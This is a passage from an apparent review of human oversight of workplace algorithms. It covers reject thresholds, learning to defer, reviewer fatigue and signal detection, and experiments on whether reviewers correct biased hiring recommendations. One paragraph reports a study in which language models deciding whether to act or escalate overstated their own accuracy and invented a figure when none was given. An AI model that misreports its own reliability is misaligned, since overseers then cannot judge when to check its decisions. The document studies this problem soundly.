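With *q* = 1, the formula is the one in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to classify an item: reject the item if the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer errors and more rejects. If the loss from a reject is *R* and the loss from an error is *C*, the threshold is 1 − *R*/*C*. The rule does not depend on what happens to a rejected item afterwards.

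Chow also assumed that the system has the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, by Fumera and colleagues, shows that a single threshold is no longer optimal when the system has to estimate the probabilities from data, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to predict. "Novelty" means that a case is unlike anything in the training data, such as the first picker to work from a wheelchair. "Ambiguity" means that the data cannot separate the possible answers, sometimes because a relevant fact is missing. Marta's March warning was ambiguous because clearing up a spill and doing nothing leave the same gap in a scanner log, and collecting more scans would not change that.

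In a newer line of research called "learning to defer", researchers use records of a reviewer's past decisions to estimate how well that person would handle each kind of case, instead of assigning the same penalty to every case the software declines to decide. A doubtful case can then stay with the software if the reviewer does even worse on cases like it.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, drop the assumption that reviewers never overturn a correct answer. They show that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on those particular cases. Almost any reviewer would meet that condition on the 585 flags, where the software is right 15% of the time. But suppose the software makes 1,000 dismissal recommendations, each with a 97% chance of being right, and a reviewer correctly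 judges 95% of both the right and the wrong ones. The reviewer catches 28 or 29 of the 30 wrongful dismissals but cancels 48 or 49 of the 970 deserved ones, so the company makes more mistakes than it would without review. At $50 a review and $10,000 per wrongful dismissal, the reviews still save money if keeping someone who merited dismissal costs less than about $4,800.

Yu and colleagues tested their approach on software that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. A model that combined six warning signs was slightly better at ranking predictions by their risk of error than the software's confidence alone, but a rule based on confidence alone led to a smaller loss, 0.416 units a day against 0.567. Missing a warm day counted as 100 times as bad as doing a review, so the combined model had to identify cases with an error risk of about 1%, and it had fewer than 100 errors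 to learn from. Employers face the same difficulty with dismissals. *C* is so large compared with *R* that they have to distinguish a recommendation that is 99% likely to be right from one that is 99.6% likely to be right, and few have enough cases with known outcomes to do that.

### Reviewers who are busy or tired

Most research on when to send a case to a person considers one model and one person, and derives the rule from a fixed set of past cases, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). Recent papers have added limits on the reviewer's time, which affect which cases should go to a person.

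*R* rises with the backlog, because half an hour on one file delays every file behind it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer checks a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds *θ*/(*κK*), where *θ* is the cost of the reviewer's time including the delay, *κ* is how quickly checking finds errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes. When the researchers made risky drafts more common, the queue grew and the threshold rose from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer no longer read drafts with a one-in-four chance of error. The model includes no laziness or automation bias; the reviewer skips these drafts because that costs less than checking them when the queue is long. In a warehouse, the queue is probably longest in the peak season, when dead scanners and blocked aisles also cause the most wrongful flags.

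*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) likewise derives a threshold for referring cases that depends on the current backlog and on the delay that one more case would cause later. But it assumes that the expert who reviews a case is always right.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier models for assuming that the human's performance stays constant. In one of its fatigue curves, a reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% and then declines towards 70%. After the warm-up, every further referral lowers *q* for later cases. The system learned to refer only the cases that justified the reviewer's effort, and it was more accurate than earlier methods that automated the same share of cases. The reviewers were simulated and the cases were images, so the experiment cannot show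 how fast an HR officer tires. The model also has to assign each case immediately to either the software or the tired reviewer, whereas a dismissal can usually wait until the next morning.

### Skill and readiness to object

A reviewer can raise *q* without any skill, because someone who cancelled nine in ten notices at random would catch 90% of the wrongful ones.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* describes the theory as a framework for judgments based on noisy evidence, such as whether a defendant is guilty. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to reviewers. They separate sensitivity (how well a person can tell wrong recommendations from right ones) from response bias (how readily the person objects given the same evidence). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also distinguishes noticing a problem from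 having the power to intervene. Marta's HR officer, for example, could cancel the warning but had no way of noticing that it was wrong.

Let *H* be the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overturns (the same as *q*) and *F* the share of correct ones. The function *Z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 10% becomes −1.28, 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Sensitivity is *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*). The criterion, *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], is low for someone who objects readily and high for someone who seldom does. Three invented reviewers of the 585 flags show the difference:

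| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Wrongful flags left, of 495 | Correct flags cancelled, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects readily | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 50 | 45 |
| Objects reluctantly | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 248 | 9 |
| Cancels at random | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 | 50 | 81 |

The first two reviewers are equally skilled, but their override rates are 84% and 44%. The random reviewer's rate is 90%, so an employer or regulator who looked only at override rates would rank the worst reviewer next to one of the two competent ones. Protection from reprisals might make the reluctant reviewer object more often, but it would not make that person better at spotting the right cases, which takes more information, time or training.

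Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A low criterion meant accepting a theme on little evidence. The three groups that received recommendations had criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the group without AI, but accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly. A fifth group could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation, and its criterion did not differ significantly from the criterion of the group without AI. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but their criteria were no different.

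Word puzzles are very different from dismissal decisions, and the participants were members of the public. But if the result also applies to dismissals, an HR officer who reads "recommend dismissal" at the top of a file may accept weaker evidence of misconduct than one who reads the same file without it, and a check of overall accuracy might not reveal the difference.

### What each kind of threshold misses

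**Confidence.** The most common rule in the research sends low-confidence recommendations to a person and lets the rest through, so it misses confident errors. Marta's scanner log established 37 idle minutes almost beyond doubt, and software that reported its confidence in that total would have given a figure near 100%. That figure would not have been the chance that she deserved a warning, which no one could have estimated from the log alone.

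Software can misestimate its own accuracy. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5, make decisions such as approving loans and then either act or escalate. The researchers used those choices to infer each model's implied estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. If software overstates its accuracy by five percentage points, a limit of 99.5% lets through everything above 94.5%, including recommendations that are wrong one time in twenty.

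After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to work through the costs step by step, it applied the threshold almost perfectly when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%.

A confidence rule also creates a legal risk. Binns and Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, point out that a process with human involvement can still be fully automated for some of the people in it. An employer that carefully reviews only its doubtful dismissals may be making "solely" automated decisions about the rest.

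**Severity.** Rules based on severity send every dismissal to a person and perhaps no warnings, as in the blueprint by Adams-Prassl and colleagues. They catch errors the software is confident about, as long as the stakes are high. (California's "primarily relies" test follows neither principle, since it depends on how heavily the employer relied on the software.) A severity rule would have missed Marta's March warning, which looked minor but led to a final warning and then a dismissal. The formula can account for such effects. If a wrongful warning raises the chance of a later $10,000 wrongful dismissal by 20 percentage points, its expected cost is at least $2,000. If a review costs $50 and the reviewer catches 90% of errors, any warning with less than a 97% chance of being right should go to a person.

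The employer chooses the value of *C*, however, and bears little of the loss. The worker loses wages, references and perhaps a home. If the employer counts only the $1,000 it expects to spend on a replacement and the occasional legal claim, its limit with the reviewer who catches one error in ten falls from 95% to 50%. It will then dismiss people without review even when the recommendation has a 40% chance of being wrong. If it counts only $500, it will never review any case. Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold behaves the same way, because halving *K* at a given cost of reviewers' time doubles the risk that a reviewer should accept without reading the case.

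Fines and compensation can push the employer's figure towards the true one only if they depend on the harm. A $500 penalty for skipping a compulsory review makes a $50 review worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds 10%. But it gives the employer no reason to choose a review that works, because a $5 review in which someone just clicks "approve" would also avoid the penalty.

**A fixed share of workers.** An employer can instead refer the lowest-ranked 5% to a manager. The workload is then predictable, since the manager reviews 500 of the 10,000 workers, which takes 167 hours at 20 minutes each. But only 100 workers merit action, so at least 400 of the referrals are wrongful. The rule would still refer 500 workers if everyone improved. If conditions deteriorated and 1,000 workers merited action, it would miss at least half of them. By contrast, Amazon's time-off-task limits count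 minutes, so it is possible for nobody to fail.

A quota makes more sense for reviewers than for workers. Yu and colleagues prove that if reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases, the employer should start with those where review is expected to save the most. Reviewers would then see a borderline dismissal before an obvious one, even if the worker in the obvious case had the lower productivity score. This ordering still depends on accurate estimates of *p*, *q* and *C*.

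**Random sampling.** Reviewing one flag in twenty at random does little for the people flagged, since it covers about 29 of the 585 and leaves some 470 wrongful flags unread. It does provide information about how often the system is right. Saketos and colleagues note that a system gets feedback on an answer only if it sends the case to an expert. If early results make one confidence level look safer than it is, the system stops referring those cases and the mistake goes uncorrected. Their algorithm assumes the lowest plausible accuracy until enough reviews have come in. An employer can get some of the same protection by always sampling a few of the recommendations that its threshold would let through.

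If software rates every dismissal in a batch 99.5% certain to be correct but only 95% are, a random sample of 100 would contain about five wrongful dismissals instead of the expected one or none. Good reviewers would notice. Reviewers who catch only one error in ten would overturn about one case in 200, which matches the error rate implied by the software's ratings. Bad reviewers can therefore make overconfident software look well calibrated, so an audit needs better reviewers than routine checks do.

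Sampling is less useful for finding missed cases when they are rare. In the example, ten of the 9,415 unflagged workers are missed cases, so a sample of 100 has about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. Sampling should work better in hiring if good candidates are more common among the applicants the software did not recommend.

These models assume that someone can eventually establish the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) doubts that this is possible for many oversight tasks. For example, a vendor of hiring software might define fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, and it is unclear whether the employer's reviewer would have to accept that definition. Without an agreed answer, nobody can calculate *p* or *q*. Oversight is also hard to test in practice. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight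 Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a checklist takes few resources but may reveal little about whether oversight works, while tests with real reviewers take a lot of resources and have to cover many different workplaces.

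## Experiments on whether reviewers correct biased hiring recommendations

Two large experiments have measured how much of the bias in hiring recommendations remains after human review, and their results seem to conflict. In the US, members of the public reproduced the racial bias in the software's recommendations almost exactly. In Germany and Italy, HR and banking professionals mostly disregarded their software's recommendations, whether or not they were discriminatory.

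### Five résumés in four minutes

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website for research studies, and paid them $8.65 for about 25 minutes. In each trial, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three applicants to interview. Two applicants were White and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers included him partly to check that participants were paying attention.

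The researchers made the other four applicants as equal as they could. They had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each of 16 jobs, asked 40 people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings for each job. They signaled race by adding names such as Todd or Jamal and memberships in student and heritage associations. All the applicants were men. Half the jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

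A participant who avoided the unqualified man had to fill three places from two White applicants and two from the other group, which meant choosing two from one group and one from the other. Someone with no racial preference would choose two White applicants about half the time.

In the first trial, participants saw no AI recommendations. In the other three, they saw a green tick or a red cross beside each résumé, which the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI model's recommendation. In the neutral trial, the researchers ticked one applicant from each group. In the severely biased trial, they ticked both applicants from one group and neither from the other. For the moderately biased trial, they copied the preferences of three real language models, which had favoured White applicants for the well-paid jobs about 74% of the time. Some participants saw these biases and others saw them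 reversed.

The table gives the predicted probability, from the researchers' statistical model, that a participant chose more White applicants than others.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 0.25 | 0.23 |
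| Severe bias towards the other group | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Participants corrected a little of the severe bias. When the software recommended only White applicants for a high-status job, they favoured White applicants in 90% of cases instead of 100%. They did not measurably correct the moderate bias, since their rates did not differ significantly from the software's own. This is the more worrying result for employers, because the moderate bias is the one that came from real models. (A few of the comparisons between moderately biased recommendations and neutral or absent ones fell short of significance.)

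The results come from 1,526 trials by 528 people. The researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 trials because the participant had picked the unqualified man, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first participants. The attention check was not very strict, since someone who picked two ticked applicants without reading anything, and then a third at random, had a two-in-three chance of passing. Some of the agreement may therefore come from people who barely looked at the résumés, although hurried recruiters may do the same.

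### What the 90% figure means

According to the University of Washington's press release on this study, participants followed the AI's recommendations 90% of the time when its bias was severe. Under moderate bias, they favoured the AI's preferred group in about 75% of trials for high-status jobs. People often report the 90% figure as how often hiring managers follow AI in general.

Most participants were not recruiters. They had to live in the US and speak fluent English, and the largest group (39%) reported a little experience in hiring or managing employees. Experience made no detectable difference to the results, which is some reason to think recruiters might behave similarly. But participants rated their own experience, and managing a few people is different from screening applicants for a living.

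The experiment's main limitation is that participants never had to overrule a recommendation that was wrong on merit, because the four main applicants were about equally good and the software never recommended the unqualified one. In the terms of signal detection theory, the experiment shows that recommendations shifted participants' criterion, but not how well participants would have told a good recommendation from a bad one.

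Each choice was defensible on its own, since an employer who interviews two good White engineers and one good Black engineer has three good candidates. The harm appears only across many vacancies. If participants choose two White applicants 75% of the time, 87.5% of the qualified White applicants get an interview, compared with 62.5% of the other qualified applicants. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.71, below the four-fifths threshold US regulators use. Under severe bias, the ratio falls to 0.58.

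Real applicants are rarely exactly equal, but when 2,400 people apply for one position, many must be hard to tell apart in two minutes. Recruiters who use the software only to break ties may feel that they are deciding independently and still pass on most of its bias.

### The test for unconscious bias

About half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants, and the rest took it afterwards. In this test, people press keys to sort faces or names, along with words such as "capable" and "unskilled". If they are faster when White faces share a key with high-status words, psychologists infer an unconscious association between the two. Employers already use such tests in training.

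According to the University of Washington's press release, bias dropped by 13% among participants who took the test first. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because task order had a statistically significant effect in combination with job status, but none of the pairwise comparisons between conditions was significant. The 13% refers to a trend in which participants who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs. For Asian applicants, the main change was that participants' preference for them for low-status jobs fell by a similar amount.

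Wilson and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the test changed how strongly participants responded to the recommendations. The test may have slightly changed participants' own preferences, but that would not make them better at correcting the software's recommendations.

Even the 8% of participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the software severely favoured the other group. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them resisted severe bias only when it matched common stereotypes. Their choices moved by only 4 points on average when the software recommended White applicants for well-paid jobs and the others for badly paid ones, but by 49 points when it did the opposite. They may have recognised only the familiar prejudice, but these groups were small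 and the analysis was exploratory.

### Professionals who disregarded the software

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the second experiment, which used real people as applicants for an artificial job (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and got 61 sums right on average. They also played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay.

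The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at the sums or repay the loan. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an "interview score" based on questions about motivation and confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so.

That summer, 1,411 professionals, half from HR and half from banking, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. HR professionals decided whom to hire for the sums, and bankers decided whom to lend to. A third of the participants had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Participants with an AI saw a grade for each characteristic it used and an overall grade, so those with the generic AI could see that gender had helped men and hurt women. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and that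 relying on the fair AI would not.

The choices affected small amounts of real money. An HR professional earned four points for every sum that one of the chosen applicants had got right, minus a 100-point wage paid to that applicant. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, and HR professionals earned about €6 on average. Applicants received a bonus only if someone chose them.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, but found no difference. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the unit behind the study, says overseers are "just as likely" to follow either kind. That is accurate but easy to misread, because participants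 were not very likely to follow either.

Participants also rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them how each one worked. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. An employer who asks reviewers how much they rely on the software may therefore learn little about how often they follow it.

Ignoring the AI cost participants money. With the generic AI, HR professionals chose applicants who averaged 59.9 correct sums, while the applicants it recommended averaged 64.8. Following it would have earned them about 84 cents more, compared with about 22 cents more for following the fair AI, so participants had a stronger financial reason to follow the AI that discriminated. These gains are probably inflated, because the models were tested on the same 528 people they were trained on. But participants without AI did no better than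 chance, so it is unlikely that professionals overrode the software because they could judge applicants better.

### Less gender bias, but whose?

The study's best-known positive finding is that the fair AI reduced gender bias, which in this case was against men. Participants without AI tended to choose women, even though slightly more than half had said beforehand that they preferred men. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared. The generic AI also shifted choices towards men. According to the summary of results, it introduced a bias against women, but in the detailed analysis this reversal appears mainly among male participants.

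German professionals preferred German applicants, and the fair AI, which ignored nationality, did not change this preference. The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians. This effect was larger among Italian professionals, who were not biased against Italians without the generic AI.

It is unclear why advice that people mostly disregarded removed one bias but not the other. Participants may have cared more about nationality, since they rated it as more important than gender when asked about their preferences at the start.

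Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether accurate and fair advice could help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate. Suppose a woman would produce seven units and a man six, and an employer hires a woman only if she seems at least two units better. An employer who has to guess might overrate her and hire her, whereas one with an accurate score would see that she is only one unit better and always reject her. They found no evidence of this effect in the experiment, as participants' preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

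Human review almost certainly reduced discrimination compared with letting the generic AI decide alone, because participants overrode so many of its recommendations. But they rejected useful recommendations along with biased ones, much like the reviewer in the earlier example who cancelled flags at random. Professionals with the generic AI were less fair to Italians than those with no AI, and did not choose better applicants.

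### Loyalty to the employer

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them, all Italian. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their organisations and of society. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and generally did not want to challenge its norms. They also said they needed clearer guidance on when to override an AI and rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well.

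This matters for laws that require a reviewer to have authority, because an HR officer may be formally free to overturn a recommendation but still see doing so as disloyal, particularly if the software favours the kind of person the company usually hires. The EDPS's condition that a reviewer's intentions should fit the role is harder to meet than a requirement for training or access to files.

However, the interviews cannot explain the experiment's results. The 13 interviewees were volunteers and may not resemble the other 1,398 participants, and nobody in the experiment had an employer to be loyal to. The interviewees also thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities such as interview performance. The experiment did not test that belief fairly, because participants saw only an interview score and never met the applicant.

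### An earlier experiment with right and wrong answers

Peng, Nushi and colleagues had already compared different kinds of software in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022). In 2019, they showed online workers eight real biographies with the job titles removed and asked them to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation. The other four came from an occupation that is easy to confuse with it, such as physicians when the task was to find surgeons. Each task therefore had a right answer, which the American study lacked for its main applicants.

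Workers without help found between 52% and 61% of the right people, depending on the occupation. Two trained models found between 78% and 89%. Workers who saw a model's recommendations found between 61% and 75%, so they improved but missed much of the gain they could have made by following the model.

The recommendations' effect on gender bias depended on the model. Without recommendations, workers were better at recognising female paralegals and teachers than male ones. These gaps shrank and were no longer statistically significant when a neural network made the recommendations. With a simpler model that counted words, workers were 15 percentage points better at recognising female paralegals than male ones, and 16 points worse at recognising female surgeons than male ones. They also accepted between 70% and 81% of the simpler model's mistakes, compared with 50% to 66% of the network's, even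 though the screen looked the same for both models.

Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted the simpler model's choices more because they found them easier to understand, but they did not test this directly. The results for single occupations also need some caution, because workers who saw random recommendations showed a significant 13-point gap against female surgeons, even though random recommendations contain no gender bias to pass on.

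### Why one group followed and the other did not

A rough way to compare the two large studies is to assume that reviewers adopt the software's choice in some share of cases and otherwise choose as they would have without it. For high-status jobs under severe bias, the American results fit reviewers adopting the software's choice in about 81% of cases, whichever group it favoured. In the European study, reviewers chose the better-graded applicant 55% of the time, which fits a share of about 10%.

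The warning about discrimination, which the American participants did not receive, cannot explain much, because the Europeans who had the fair AI were told that it would *not* discriminate and disregarded it just as often. Confusion is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers used comprehension questions to screen out 427 of the 1,340 people who started the HR version.

A more plausible explanation is that the Americans had little other basis for choosing. They had four minutes to rank four equally good résumés, so a green tick was enough to decide between them. The Europeans compared two short lists of characteristics on which the applicants visibly differed. They had also just told the researchers which characteristics they preferred, and had seen these preferences repeated on the screen. Someone who has said that education matters most has a reason to choose the better-educated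 applicant, whatever the overall grade. It would not have been obvious to them that these preferences were a poor guide to who could add up quickly.

Gaudeul and colleagues call the Europeans' behaviour "algorithm aversion" in their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The label fits in that these participants would have earned more by following the AI. But no group received the same advice from a human expert, so they may have been averse to advice in general.

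Professional background could also matter, and Peng and colleagues' findings suggest that the software could too. The two studies differ in all these respects, so they cannot show which difference mattered most. A useful next experiment would give recruiters the American task and vary only how close the applicants are in quality.

Other research suggests that people rely less on hiring software once they notice its bias. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) that found this among 260 participants, who saw recommendations favouring German or Turkish applicants. In the American study, each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations and one moderately biased set. A recruiter who uses the same software for a year has more chances to notice a pattern, but may also stop looking for one.

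### What a laboratory leaves out

People may behave better in a study than at work. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment in which résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks from American employers than those with Black-sounding names. Their own participants showed no significant racial preference without AI. Attitudes may have changed in twenty years, but participants may also have guessed that the study was about race, because one of the applicants was treasurer of a Black Student Union. In the European study, the researchers asked participants about gender and nationality before the first choice. They acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, at least when describing their own behaviour.

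Nobody in these experiments had to work with the person they hired, explain the choice to a manager or defend it in court. Such accountability could make recruiters more or less likely to correct a biased recommendation. A recruiter who must justify every rejection may read the résumé more carefully. But if only overrides require a written explanation, approving the recommendation is safer for the recruiter, and the European interviews suggest that many professionals would be reluctant to stand out.

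Recruiters can also telephone an applicant, ask a colleague or leave a file until the next morning, which participants could not do. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's own, and that more deliberation made the lists even fairer. This result conflicts with that of the American experiment, although it concerns gender instead of race.

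Dismissal decisions resemble these experiments even less. Participants compared strangers and could at worst deny someone an interview or a few euros. The HR officer who reviewed Marta's warning had nobody to compare her with and had to decide whether a single accusation was true. The officer could also have asked her about it, which no participant in any of the three experiments could do.

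## Experiments on why reviewers agree and what makes them more careful

Researchers have proposed several causes of rubber-stamping. Approving a file without reading it takes less effort. Reviewers come to trust software that is usually right, so checking it seems pointless. People who share a decision with software may feel less responsible for it, and people in a hurry use rules of thumb, such as doing what the software recommends. Disagreeing can also have personal consequences for a reviewer, such as an argument with a manager. Experiments have tested some of these causes much better than others.

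### Effort, and trust in software that is usually right

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* combines effort and trust in one model. A reviewer can follow a recommendation without effort, or spend effort *C* to learn the right answer for certain. If being right is worth 1, the reviewer checks only when the recommendation has less than a 1 − *C* chance of being right. This cutoff resembles the escalation threshold described earlier, except that the reviewer sets it privately, according to their own effort.

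Suppose *C* is 0.1. If every recommendation has an 85% chance of being right, the reviewer checks them all and makes no mistakes. If the software improves to 92%, the reviewer stops checking and gets 8% of the decisions wrong, so better software leads to worse final decisions. The model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but real reviewers can check a correct recommendation and wrongly reject it.

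To test the model, Dell’Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters and paid them their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a programming job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell’Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a right answer. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the other 32 counted towards the results. Recruiters learned after each practice application whether they had been right. One group worked without an AI, while the others had one for the last eight practice applications. Dell’Acqua told recruiters in the instructions how accurate their AI was.

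| AI | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters relied more on better software, as the model predicts. But they were almost equally accurate with the two imperfect AIs, and the one-percentage-point gap could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the better AI made recruiters less accurate rests on a second measure, which also took their confidence into account. On that ten-point scale, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

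The results on time are clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters without AI. Recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those without it, so the better AI did not measurably make them less attentive. The weaker AI made recruiters more careful, or perhaps just slower, since the number of clicks barely differed.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, thinks these recruiters agreed with the AI too little. Those with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but their own judgment lowered that to 74%. The group whose AI was always right still wrongly overrode it in about 15% of cases. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, and notes that the instructions gave the better AI warmer praise as well as a higher accuracy figure, so recruiters may have been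 reacting to the praise.

The follow rates also don't fit well with the accuracy figures. If following the AI means giving the same yes-or-no answer, recruiters with the weaker AI must have overturned about 95% of its wrong recommendations and only 31% of its right ones. That would be surprising, because recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, so "following" may mean something stricter than giving the same answer.

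Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI. They also gained less from the AI that was always right (11 percentage points, compared with 17 for less experienced recruiters), probably because they were more willing to trust their own judgment. This suggests that experienced reviewers are most useful where the software is often wrong, or where they can find out something missing from its data, like the spill in Marta's warehouse. It doesn't show that employers should buy worse software.

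### Responsibility, warnings and the display

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether different instructions and a different display would make people check recommendations more carefully. The 93 participants were mostly psychology students, and only ten had experience in HR. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two management jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to choose five. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

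The experiment had a 3 by 2 design, meaning that it combined three sets of instructions with two displays:

- One group received only general information about the dashboard.
- A second group also read that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information.
- A third group read that the GDPR obliged them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

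Within each group, some participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, warned participants opened 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the general group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 in the general group. Most other measures of checking did not differ significantly, and the warning did not improve the choices. Warned participants picked 4.4 of the five right applicants on average in both tasks, while the general group picked 4.1 in the first and 4.5 in the second.

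Scores this close to five left little room for improvement, and a sample of 93 can reveal only fairly large effects. Participants may also have done some of the extra checking in the wrong place. Those who spent longer on the individual pages, where the errors were visible, tended to choose better, but time spent on the transcripts had no significant link with good choices. The link with time on the individual pages does not prove that checking helped, because people who are good at the task may also read more.

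Warned participants did rate their own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for those who weren't warned. But two of the four questions in that rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the assessments without checking them, so the rating partly measures effort. An employer that warned its reviewers and then surveyed them could easily conclude that the warning had improved their decisions.

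The instructions about responsibility had no significant effect on checking, on the choices or on how participants rated them. Participants given these instructions reported feeling more responsible than the general group did (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), so they had not ignored the instructions. The result counts against diffuse responsibility as the main cause of rubber-stamping, at least among students working with an invented vacancy.

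Flight simulations had suggested the opposite. In experiments from 2000 by Skitka and colleagues, which Kupfer and colleagues cite, people held responsible for their overall performance or accuracy checked the automation more and made better decisions. One possible reason for the difference is that laboratory participants already expect someone to evaluate them. Another is that people seem to improve when they have to answer for how they decide, but not when they have to answer for the result. Skitka and colleagues also found that crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals, so having a second person sign off on a dismissal may add little.

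The display affected only how long participants spent on the overview page. Those who saw a single percentage spent less time there (106 seconds against 181 in the first task), possibly because they had fewer numbers to read. They checked the rest of the dashboard as much as the others did and chose equally well. Kupfer and colleagues nevertheless recommend warnings and less aggregated data to improve decisions, which goes further than their results.

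Kupfer and colleagues offer only a theory about time pressure. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people who are short of time rely on shortcuts, and they read critically only when they have both time and motivation. All their participants had the same ten-minute limit, and everyone in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had four minutes, so neither study could measure the effect of extra time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked faster on the second half of the applications without becoming less accurate, but they chose their own pace.

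### Managers who avoid low ratings

How hard it is for a reviewer to disagree with the system depends on whom they have to face. An HR officer who has never met the worker finds it easier to approve a warning, but a supervisor who will see the worker the next morning may find cancelling it easier.

Lin, Cheng and Humphreys studied how supervisors use algorithmic recommendations in *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, an article in *The Accounting Review*. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee with help from an algorithm that scored customer relationships. About 60% used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one. Reluctance to use the low recommendation was associated with concern about damaging the relationship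 with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was faulty.

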